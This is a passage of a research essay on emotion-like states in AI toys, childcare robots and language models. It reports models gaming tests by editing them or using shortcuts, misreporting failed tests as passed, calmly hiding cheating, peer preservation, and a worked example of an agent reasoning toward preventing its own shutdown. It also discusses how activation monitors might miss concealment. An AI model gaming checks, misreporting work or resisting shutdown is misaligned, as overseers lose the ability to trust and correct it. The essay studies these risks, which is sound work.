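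Most of the parents and educators nevertheless thought such toys could help children learn to communicate. Nearly half of the practitioners who answered the survey didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said the sector needed more guidance.

Goodacre and Gibson kept the study small, with fourteen children and one toy, so that they could observe play closely. A study of this size can't show how often AI toys fail or whether they harm development. An ordinary teddy bear wouldn't have comforted the sad boy either, but the AI toy told him to cheer up.

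Gabbo could have given him a much better answer without having any emotions. Mishearing a three-year-old is forgivable, but a toy that may have misheard a child should not keep the fun going. It could ask the child to repeat it, or suggest finding a grown-up. In the terms of the simulated nursery, a possible "I'm sad" should have had enough insistence to interrupt the game.

### High marks on written tests

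Language models do much better on written tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. In one question, a colleague bursts into tears because he has lost his job and you will be taking over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes and must choose among five responses, such as cancelling the meeting or inviting him to it.

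The full questions for at least three of the tests are available online, so the models may have been trained on some of them. But that probably isn't the whole explanation. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new questions of the same kinds, which people found about as hard overall as the originals, and writing such questions requires some knowledge of emotions.

Models also do well when they write their own replies. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people across four experiments to compare responses to short accounts of good and bad experiences. In the third experiment, the responses came from trained crisis-line volunteers and ChatGPT-4. Readers rated the volunteers' compassion at 3.47 out of 5 on average and the model's at 4.08. They preferred the model's response 74%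 of the time when they didn't know who had written each one, and 62% when they did.

### Why both results can be true

The written tests leave out most of the difficulties with Gabbo. Someone has already noticed what happened and described it clearly, without the noise in the room. A toy has to pick out a small child's voice, decide whether a remark is a joke or a request for comfort, and answer before the child wanders off.

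Errors at these steps add up. Suppose a toy hears a three-year-old correctly 75% of the time, recognises a need for comfort in 90% of those cases, and then chooses a good reply 81% of the time, the models' average score on the written tests. The chance that everything goes right is

$$0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.81 \approx 0.55$$

A model that always chose the best reply would raise this only to about 68%. Better hearing would help more than further training in emotional intelligence, at least until the toy could hear almost everything.

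The studies also differ from childcare in who judges the response. The tests have answer keys based on psychological theory or expert opinion, and the people who rated compassion were reading about somebody else's troubles. Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people who receive the replies, or to longer relationships. A written reply that acknowledges someone's feelings may impress an adult reader but not comfort a toddler who wants to be picked up.

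Gabbo's reply to "I love you" probably has another cause. It reads like the output of a safety rule that overrode the conversation. If so, the underlying model may have understood the child. The product still failed the child, who heard only the final reply.

A better test would measure how quickly a child recovers from being upset. With a parent in the room, researchers could wait for an ordinary upset, such as a broken biscuit, and time how long the child takes to go back to playing. They could compare a toy that responds to each remark without using earlier ones with a toy that keeps a record of the upset for the next half hour, speaks more quietly, stops offering games and checks on the child again. The second toy would have an emotion-like state. The comparison should also include an ordinary soft toy, since children might recover faster with it than with either of the others.

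### McCarthy's advice to leave emotions out

John McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats but opposed giving robots human-like emotions. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he argues that robots will need to know a great deal about their own thinking, but one section is titled "Robots Should Not be Equipped with Human-like Emotions".

According to McCarthy, human emotions control which ideas come to mind. Anger, for example, brings up thoughts about its target and about ways to attack. Chemicals produce this effect in people, and we inherited the mechanism from animals that it suits well. A programmer could imitate it by giving a robot a numerical fear level that affects which facts enter its short-term memory. McCarthy says that this would take special effort, so he rejects the view, which he attributes to Sloman and Croucher, that sufficiently intelligent robots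 would automatically have human-like emotions.

McCarthy also thinks it would be a mistake. A robot that must react to danger should have that reaction among its goals and rank it with the others, since reacting directly to a perceived danger is what we call panic. He adds that robots shouldn't let a subgoal replace the goal it was meant to serve, as happens when people hold on to ideas of good and bad that they learned to please their parents. When the toy said "Let's keep the fun going" to a sad child, it made a small version of this mistake by pursuing fun instead of the child's happiness, which the fun was meant to serve.

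The argument against panic is convincing for a carer, but it doesn't rule out every emotion-like state. A child's crying could prompt the robot to recall what upset her last time and what helped. McCarthy objects to ideas coming up "in an uncontrolled way", but this recall would be controlled, because the robot would still choose what to do by its ordinary ranking of goals.

McCarthy's remaining reason is that if robots are visibly sad, bored or angry, people will respond to them as persons, "starting with children", and robots may end up with a status in human society, which he says is complicated enough already. This is a reason to limit what a robot displays, whatever is going on inside it. That advice is also the hardest to follow in childcare, as he seems to have realised.

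### The robot that had to pretend

McCarthy's (2004) short story *The Robot and the Baby* is about a household robot called R781. The law requires its makers to ensure that no child will mistake it for a person, so it looks like a giant metal spider, has an unpleasant voice and doesn't talk to children under eight. Its owner, who is addicted to alcohol and crack, neglects her 23-month-old son, Travis. When the robot warns her that he won't eat and will die without human love, she tells it to love him itself.

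R781 can't love, so it considers whether to simulate love. Its program gives Travis's death a value of −0.883 and his believing that the robot is a person −0.900. Based on those two values alone, it should let him die. The mother's order changes the result. The robot gives simulating love a value of 0.902, which outweighs the rule against posing as a person by 0.002. It covers itself with a blanket, makes a face like a Barbie doll's and speaks to Travis in a mother's sing-song voice. He drinks his bottle and falls asleep.

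Much in the story supports the case for affectionate robots. Travis nearly dies because of a rule meant to protect children from false attachments. He needs affection as well as food, and simulated affection is enough to keep him alive. A paediatrician in the story says that the hours of carrying and rocking were important, and that even the best child welfare centre would give him much less.

What the story denies is that R781 loves Travis. The computer scientists in it say that they could program a robot to love but haven't done so. Their evidence is that R781 has no attachment to Travis in particular, since any other baby who led to the same calculations would have received the same care. (Tens of thousands of philosophers reply that a robot could never love, or that the idea makes no sense. The chairman rules them out of order.)

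As soon as R781 calculates that Travis can barely survive without it, the rule against posing as a person will take priority again and the robot will drop him "like a hot potato", so a committee votes to order it to go on caring for him. The order provides part of what love would have provided, a commitment to one child that lasts beyond the emergency. But that commitment is still narrow. When a caller asks why R781 didn't try to find Travis a family that would give him a good education, it answers that its program interprets a metaphorical order in the narrowest reasonable way.

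McCarthy invented both the numbers and the outcome, so the story is no evidence that a blanket and a doll's face would save a real baby. But it illustrates bad weights well. A designer who first ruled out letting a child die would not have needed to rely on 0.002. The ending is also surprisingly gloomy about McCarthy's own policy. The government allows childcare robots five years later, and many children become more attached to them than to their parents. The makers respond by making the nannies rather severe, but nicer when the parents are nicer.

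### The case against robot nannies

Noel and Amanda Sharkey fear something like McCarthy's ending. They think the illusion that a robot has a mind becomes a harmful deceit when it lures a child into a false relationship or makes parents overestimate what the robot can do. If the robot also provides nearly all of the child's care, they think the child would form an insecure attachment at best and might well develop an attachment disorder. They don't object to every illusion, or to robots as toys or teaching aids.

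There is good evidence that children readily treat robots as if they were alive. In one study, preschool children said much the same things about the robot dog AIBO as about a stuffed dog, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot 39 times. When Kismet, the robot with the expressive face, failed to answer children, they said it was deaf, ill or shy. Their opinion hardly changed when researchers showed them how it worked.

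Sharkey and Sharkey dispute the comparison between robots and the dolls and puppets that children have always played with. They argue that the child controls what a doll says, and that a child left alone with a puppet soon discovers that it does nothing. A robot keeps acting when no adult is there, so a child has less reason to think of it as pretence.

Another reply is that a robot would be better than neglect. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned children in orphanages either to move to foster families or to stay, and those who stayed did far worse intellectually. Harlow's monkeys were also braver with a cloth mother than without one. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that robots might be better than nothing in such conditions, but only as a last resort, because an understaffed nursery could use the same argument to avoid hiring people. They also accept that occasional use may do no more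 harm than a few hours of television.

Prescott's *Robots are not just tools* responds to a set of principles for robotics, including one that robots shouldn't be deceptive. He questions the idea of deception, arguing that the line between real and artificial psychological capacities may prove baseless. If a robot really did care, a child who thought so would not be mistaken. That is possible, but it doesn't justify a toy whose makers have no reason to think it cares.

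The Sharkeys' prediction about attachment depends on robots responding badly, and robots are improving. In 2010 they thought it would be extremely difficult to specify rules for adapting conversation to a child as a good carer does. Language models can learn to adapt from examples, without anyone writing the rules. Nobody knows how a child would turn out after years with a very responsive robot, and running the experiment would be unethical. However, better responses would not answer the charge of deception, because they would make the illusion stronger.

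Stability may be the hardest demand for a commercial product to meet. A manufacturer can change a robot's behaviour overnight or go out of business, even though the robot itself never gets tired or moves to another city. A two-year-old won't understand why her nanny is different this morning, and unpredictability is one cause of insecure attachment. A manufacturer selling a long-term carer would have to promise years of support and introduce changes slowly.

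### Showing concern without having it

Scheutz argues in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* that every way of designing a social robot risks harm. If the robot shows no emotion, people will interpret this as indifference. If it shows emotion it doesn't have, it may get the display wrong and upset people, or get it right and lead them to form a one-sided bond that somebody can exploit. If it has genuine emotions, they may not match human ones, and the robot may suffer.

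He concludes that researchers should develop robots with affect anyway, as the lesser evil. He argues that people won't stop reacting emotionally to machines, and that the machines are coming regardless. He also expects affect to help a robot make good enough decisions when time is short, though he says researchers must compare robots with and without it to find out.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a robot can be responsive without claiming to feel anything. It can lower its voice, hold out the lost rabbit and truthfully say, "You're sad. Let's find Daddy." A young child may still conclude that the robot loves her, as some seem to have concluded about Gabbo, so this design reduces the deception without removing it. Sending her to her father also helps keep her main bond with a parent. A robot in sole charge of her for months would have no parent to send her to, which is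 a strong reason to avoid that arrangement. Giving the robot genuine emotions would not solve the problem unless they made it respond better, and it would add the possibility of suffering.

Goodacre and Gibson take a similar position on toys. According to The Childhood Trust, the charity that commissioned their study, they recommend that regulators limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children. They also advise families to keep the toys in shared rooms and to talk with children about what the toy says.

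### Rules on AI toys and companions

American states have gone further. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a ban on making or selling any toy with a "companion chatbot", which lasts until 1 January 2031. According to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), the law defines a toy as a product for children under 16 to play with. A companion chatbot is one that gives human-like, adaptive responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law gives no starting date, but California laws of this kind normally take effect on the following 1 January.

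New York's governor signed a five-year ban on chatbot toys on 24 November. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000 a day (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). The ban starts on 22 February 2027 and is not aimed at a bear that only plays recorded stories (GeekRadar, 2026, *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February*). Shops in New York can therefore still sell AI toys this Christmas, but Amazon and other retailers have begun to remove them after reports of inappropriate behaviour (Coleman, 2026, *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season*).

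Companion chatbots outside toys remain legal in California, where a law in force since 1 January 2026 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors. A growing number of other states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026, according to The Genius of Play's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026). A notice is useful for a teenager, but it will probably do little for a four-year-old, judging by the children who met Kismet. In China, two industry bodies issued guidance on companion robots in July, which China Daily describes as an initiative rather than a law.

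Under California's definition, the ban clearly covers a toy that remembers a child and comforts her well, but it may not cover one that forgets her every time, even though forgetting makes it a worse companion. The ban may also miss the product that worries the Sharkeys most, a robot sold to parents as a nanny, because a robot meant for care rather than play may not count as a toy.

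## Emotion-like states in systems built on language models

McCarthy thought that giving a robot human-like emotions would take special effort. It may instead take effort to keep them out of a machine that runs on a language model, because the model can develop something like a fear level without anyone programming one.

Sofroniew and colleagues trace this to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text written mostly by people, and representing the emotions of a frustrated customer or a desperate character in a novel helps it predict what comes next. In the second, developers train the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant. They can't specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model relies on what it learned about people for the rest. For example, if the assistant has just failed the same test ten times, the model may draw on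 text about people losing patience in that position.

### How to find an emotion vector

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion.
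3. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). They averaged these numbers over all the stories for one emotion, leaving out the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
4. They subtracted the average across the different emotions, and then removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

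Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. If the desperate stories average (5, 2) and the stories as a whole average (3, 2), the "desperate" vector is the difference, (2, 0). Researchers can then measure how far the activity goes in that direction on any new text. They can also add some of the vector to the activity while the model runs, which they call steering.

The researchers tested whether the vectors respond to meaning or just to emotional words. They wrote a message from a user who has taken a painkiller for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell just before the model's reply. In another version, the user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, so it didn't simply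 reflect the user's mood.

The vectors also differ from one another mainly in a way that matches people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a correlation of 0.81. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found the same pattern in two small open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The match with ratings of intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. They didn't test steering, but *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that steering along positive and negative directions works in three open models. A designer who chooses a model other than Claude will therefore probably still be working with emotion vectors.

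### What the model chooses

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They drew up 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer from every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score. In chess, where these scores are used to rate players, the gap between two players' scores predicts how often the higher-rated one wins. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

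Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering the model by adding "blissful" while it read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the chess scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

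These effects are large, but they may have a mundane explanation. Adding "hostile" to the words "format data into tables" may make the activity itself seem hostile, and the model already turns down hostile activities. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues more generally that steering with a concept can change a model's output simply because the model uses that concept to predict text. The model also only stated its preferences and never had to carry out the activities.

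### Desperation and cheating

The results on cheating matter more to a designer because they concern what a model does during a job. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude coding tasks that it could not complete without cheating. One required it to add up a list of numbers faster than a legitimate program could. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and jumped when the model began reasoning about whether to cheat. The model identified a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and used a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. Activation fell once the tests passed.

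Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less often. Both vectors also affected other kinds of misconduct in simulated situations. When the researchers turned "calm" down, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they turned "desperate" up, cheating increased just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so a reader would have had no warning.

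Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, measured a similar effect in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They made a vector they call "task badness" from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and avoided emotional words. On a coding task with contradictory tests, Qwen normally cheated 97% of the time, usually by editing the tests. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut this to 39%, while subtracting the same amount of desperation reduced cheating less. On another task, adding task badness raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%.

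This suggests that much of what "desperate" picks up is information that the task is going badly. But the emotional part also has an effect. When the researchers split task badness into parts, the mood-related part reduced cheating most.

The pattern also varies between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. In Gemma-4-31B, it rose before cheating on one benchmark but not on another.

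Pressure in the instructions may matter less than pressure that builds up during the work. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Some instructions mentioned repeated failure or included a threat of shutdown. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts. The effect of the added pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ozer and Nti studied behaviour rather than internal activity, so desperation could have risen in all the conditions. Still, their results give designers little reason to expect that politer instructions would stop the cheating.

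### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors in Claude follow whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. If Claude writes about a grieving widow, the vectors follow her grief and may return to following the assistant's emotions when the story ends. The researchers found no persistent state like the mood that can make a person irritable all afternoon after a bad morning. They also say their results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

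Something like a mood can still build up over a long job, because the model can use the whole conversation each time it produces a token. After 20 failed tests, it can infer again from the record of all 20 that the job is going badly. Unlike a frustrated employee's manager, the designer can start a new conversation with only the task and a neutral list of what the model has tried, which would probably remove much of the build-up.

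Goldenberg and Gross hold that an emotion must reorganise processing, and they object that each step of a language model's computation has a fixed structure. This is a good objection if the reorganising has to happen within a single step, but the Qwen experiment found a change in strategy over a whole job. With more task badness, the model recognised just as often that the tests were impossible, but it gave up on honest fixes sooner. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly proposes that an emotion-like state does more than imitate emotion if it reorganises the system's strategy in ways that improve or worsen its work, for instance by making shortcuts stand out.

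Another doubt is whether the vectors represent Claude's own emotions. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that Claude uses the same vectors for itself and for others, which fits a system that only has beliefs about emotions at least as well as one that has emotions.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It extracted a "pain" vector from 25 open models and measured it during short conversations. The reading was 0.43 standard deviations above average when the user insulted the model or kept rejecting its work, and 0.60 below average when the user was suffering. A user's broken arm or kidney stone produced some of the lowest readings. The reading also fell when insults like "You're an idiot" were changed to "I'm an idiot". However, each measurement was taken just before the model replied, so the vector may represent the pain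 of whoever speaks next.

### Emotions or situations?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes a different explanation of the vectors. A model may represent features of its situation, such as how few options are left, who is watching and what it can undo. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from emotional stories will partly match those features. On this account, activation of the "desperate" vector rises because the model has run out of legitimate options, and falls when it finds any way forward, honest or not.

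Peiris draws on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In one set of tests, adding positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and adding negative emotions made them less common. Adding the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as adding "paranoid". Peiris thinks both simply put the model in a situation that calls for care. In another episode, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented a wrong proof of something unprovable.

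The last example isn't very convincing, since a student who thinks a wrong proof is right will be satisfied too. It also isn't strange for unpleasant emotions to have opposite effects, because in people fear often leads to caution and desperation to recklessness. Peiris replies, fairly, that if any emotion can explain any behaviour, the emotional account becomes hard to refute. The painkiller result doesn't help settle the question, because a dangerous dose is both frightening and a dangerous situation.

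A better test would use cases in which the model hid what it had done. Anthropic's researchers found active features for concealment and avoiding suspicion in such episodes, but the published analysis doesn't include readings from the emotion vectors. Whether those readings changed matters more to a designer than what the state is called, because if they stayed flat, a monitor for desperation would miss a model that was calmly hiding its actions.

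### Does the state help the model do its work?

Steering can't show whether a model needs an emotion-like state to behave as it does, because strengthening a state can change behaviour that doesn't normally depend on it. Williams describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracked which tasks the model preferred. Strengthening that direction changed the model's choices, but removing it left them essentially the same.

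Experiments that remove emotion directions also need a control that removes a similar amount of the model's activity. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models and had the models judge whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by more than 9 percentage points in both models, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 1 point. This difference is not clear evidence that the models rely on emotion, because the emotion directions contained about 5% and 8% of the models' activity (measured by its squared size), while the random ones contained less than 1%.

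When the two removals were equal in size, removing emotion directions lowered scores by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random directions. For film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points, which could be chance. Even the result for tweets may not be about emotion, since the emotion directions overlap heavily with the simple difference between positive and negative text. Similarly, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that removing emotion vectors makes models worse at recognising emotions but doesn't stop them entirely. Such vectors should matter most for recognising emotions, so these results provide little evidence about whether they help with programming.

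An ablation test of a coding assistant would have to use tasks that it can complete honestly, because on an impossible task every "success" is a cheat. Researchers would compare the intact model with three altered ones: one without the emotion vectors, one without equally large random directions, and one without plain information about how the job is going. If honest success fell as much in the second and third models as in the first, the emotion vectors would have no special importance. If it fell mainly in the first, and still fell after researchers restored the information about progress, that would be good evidence that emotion helps. If it didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may store the same information elsewhere.

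The tests should cover conduct as well as ability. Tagliabue and colleagues added their pain vector to a mid-sized Qwen model and told it to press one of two buttons. It chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one 94% of the time, yet its accuracy on factual questions was 69%, compared with 68.5% before. A test of general knowledge would have found nothing wrong. (They had first trained the model to stop denying that it could feel pain, so the public version might behave differently.)

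The Qwen experiment on cheating gives part of the answer. The researchers subtracted increasing amounts of task badness, measured as a fraction of the size of the model's activity.

| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Honest runs: replies pointing out the contradiction after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | not given |
| 0.125 | 83% | not given |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
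| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

With the largest amount, the model stopped cheating because it could no longer detect that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. The model therefore needs some of the information in this direction. Up to 0.25, however, its general abilities stayed about the same, which suggests that it can lose a fair amount of the pressure without doing worse work.

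### Suppressing, monitoring or training for composure

A developer can suppress these states by subtracting a vector while the model runs. Based on the table, a developer who chose the amount by looking only at the cheating rate would pick 0.5 and get an assistant that reports broken software as working. Even at 0.25, in the runs without cheating, the model kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit, so the developer would also need a rule for stopping and reporting that the task is impossible.

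Developers could also try to suppress the states by training the model not to express them. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that this may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them, and that the model could learn to hide other things as a result. The model's text is already an unreliable guide to these states, since it stayed calm while the model cheated.

Monitoring leaves the model unchanged and raises an alarm when the activation of a vector such as "desperate" rises. The main difficulty is false alarms. In the Qwen experiment, 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated. Suppose the same rate applies to 1,000 hard jobs, 50 of which end in cheating. An alarm set at that level might catch all 50, but it would also go off in about 694 of the 950 honest jobs, so only about one alarm in 15 would be right.

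A rise within one run is a better signal. Given one run with cheating and one without, the rise is larger in the cheating run 77% of the time. A sudden drop in task badness may be more useful still. After Qwen had tampered with the tests, task badness fell from 6.5% of the size of the model's activity to 0.8%, while in honest runs it was still 5.6% at the end. A real solution would presumably cause a drop too, but when task badness stays high for a long time and then falls abruptly, a person has good reason to inspect the last change.

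Developers would have to build and test a monitor separately for each model. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions was clearest in the earlier layers of one model and the later layers of the other, so a monitor that reads the wrong layer may detect almost nothing. In GPT-OSS, an alarm based on task badness couldn't have distinguished cheating from honest failure. If Peiris is right, monitoring emotions could miss concealment altogether.

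Training for composure means changing what the model learns to do under pressure. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest adding more examples of resilience to the text used in the first stage of training, and teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation. This is the least tested of the three policies but the most attractive, because a composed assistant would still register the failure and respond to it better.

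If the training changes only the tone, it could produce the calm, methodical cheating that Sofroniew and colleagues have already seen. If it goes deeper, it may remove useful worry. In Mythos Preview, negative emotions made the model stop and think before doing something destructive, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5, turning down "nervous" made one kind of misconduct more common. A childcare robot that stays composed when a pill is missing is helpful only if it still counts the pills. Training can also have unintended effects. The second stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training reduced "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", but it also increased "gloomy".

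A developer can check for these problems by giving the trained model hard jobs that it can finish, impossible jobs, and jobs where the quickest solution would destroy something. The model should keep working on the hard jobs, report that the impossible ones can't be done, and stop to ask before destroying anything. Its score shouldn't depend on how calm it sounds.

Before trying any of this, the developer should reread the instructions. Ozer and Nti had told their models that a task would count as complete when all the tests passed, which left it unclear what to do if a test was wrong. After they added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority, none of the seven models they ran cheated in 280 more attempts.

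## Whether a general assistant needs drives of its own

The coding assistants in these experiments got their tasks in writing, with tests attached. A general assistant often gets much less guidance. Suppose Maria asks a very capable one to help look after her father, who is 84 and lives alone. She mentions his bills, pills and hospital appointments, "and anything else that comes up". An assistant for this job could be designed with no goals, with only the goals she gives it, or with a built-in drive to care for people.

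| Design | What it can do for him | What it can't do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, with no goals beyond answering | Tell Maria that his heart tablets will run out on Thursday | Order more | Maria doesn't think to ask |
| Agent, with only the goals people give it | Order the tablets and pay the bills | Help with a problem outside those goals | Pursuing a badly worded goal too far |
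| Carer, with a drive to care for people | Notice that he has stopped eating, and act | Simply do as he says | Overruling him for his own good |

### An adviser that wants nothing

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favours the adviser. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no preference about what happens next. The hurricane model described earlier already works this way for storms. Scientist AI would do the same for any question that someone can put into words, including questions about people. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study sociopaths without behaving like a sociopath.

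Bengio thinks ordinary language models pick up human drives by learning to imitate human writing. His best example is "peer preservation", in which AI systems protect other AIs from shutdown by disobeying instructions. This doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, but it is very human. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the same explanation, but only as a possibility.

Scientist AI's training differs from that of ordinary models in two main ways. First, its developers would rewrite the training text to distinguish "someone said the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat". Most text would take the first form, while measurements, proofs and hypotheses would take the second. Second, as Bengio explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, the model has to explain why somebody said something and also estimate the probability that it is true. A user can then ask about the Earth itself rather than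 what people would say about it.

The other difference is that the model is adjusted only to fit existing data, not in response to the effects of its answers. Bengio's reason is that an adviser rewarded when its predictions come true could get more reward by making the world easier to predict, for instance by killing everyone.

A separate piece of code decides whether to release each answer. It asks the same model how likely harm is if the answer goes out (*p*) and if it doesn't (*q*), and withholds the answer if

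$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}>\alpha$$

Suppose the chance of harm is 2% with the answer and 0.1% without it. The left side is then about 3.0, so a system with α = 1 withholds the answer. Bengio considers the threshold a choice for society because it depends on how much risk people will accept.

In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched to build Scientist AI, announced a formal safety argument for the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument is that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Suppose a harmful scheme needed 50 answers to be wrong in particular ways, and each had a 10% chance of being wrong in the required way by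 accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 50 would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. However, a single shared fault could bias all 50 answers at once, so the argument depends heavily on the assumption that such faults are rare.

The argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) covers only hidden goals inside the predictor. The paper excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents that contain the predictor. It also specifies what rewriting the training text must achieve, but gives no algorithm for doing so.

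Even an honest adviser's prediction can affect the outcome. If it tells Maria that her father will probably be in a care home within a year, she may book him a place, making the prediction come true. If it had said that he would manage at home, that might have come true instead. Bengio proposes including the forecast's release in the question, so that the model predicts what will happen if Maria reads that particular forecast. The guardrail can then check whether releasing it would do harm.

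### People want things done

The usual objection to Scientist AI is that customers want systems that act. Suppose a job takes 500 small steps. An AI that only gives advice can suggest each step instantly, but if the user needs a minute to read and carry out each one, the job will take her more than eight hours. An agent could do it while she slept. Companies that sell agents would therefore probably take most of the market from companies that sell advice, even if the advice were safer.

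Bengio accepts that there is demand for agents. In the short term, he wants companies to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by agents they don't fully trust. 80,000 Hours estimated that training an equally capable monitor would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio agreed, although he thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm. In the longer term, he plans to turn the predictor into an agent by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal.

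That agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models. When Bengio gave the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and a rough first version was still only planned. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described researchers as still building the system. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that critics worry the system could arrive too late to matter.

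Bengio's plan also changes the design by adding code around the predictor that picks actions to achieve Maria's goals. This gives her an agent, even if the predictor itself still has no goals. A predictor without goals therefore looks more useful as part of a general assistant than as the whole of one.

### Survival as a means to an end

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that an agent with only the goals people give it will act as if it had a goal of surviving, even if nobody gave it one. Omohundro uses "drives" for tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Unlike hunger, these drives don't have to grow out of a need. He expects almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

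Suppose Maria's agent has the goal of getting every one of her father's bills paid on time this year. It estimates a 99% chance of success if it keeps running and an 80% chance if the family switches it off and takes over. It also thinks there is a 5% chance that they will. Its overall chance of success is then

$$0.95\times0.99+0.05\times0.80=0.9805$$

If it could prevent the shutdown, the chance would rise to 99%. The agent isn't afraid of anything, but it cares only about the bills, so it has no reason to give up even this gain of slightly less than one percentage point. Access to Maria's savings would also help, in case her father's account ran low.

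This conclusion depends on several assumptions, and a designer can change some of them.

- **The goal lasts beyond the shutdown.** An agent that has to pay one bill in the next five seconds gains nothing from surviving until tomorrow.
- **The agent can predict a shutdown and do something about it.** A chess program "wants" to win but has no move that affects its power supply. This protection weakens as assistants gain access to email, money and other computers.
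- **The agent maximises.** If a 95% chance of success is good enough, as in Simon's stopping rules, 98.05% already meets the target. At a target of 98.5%, however, the agent would again have a reason to interfere.
- **A shutdown counts as failure.** The goal could instead be to pay the bills until the family says stop. But the details matter, because if a shutdown counted as complete success, the agent could raise its chance from 99% to 100% by getting itself switched off.

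Omohundro's argument is strong for capable agents with open-ended goals, and much weaker for small jobs with a clear end. His phrase "of any design" seems too broad, since a predictor that selects no actions wouldn't meet his argument's conditions. Bengio's project is largely an attempt to build such a system.

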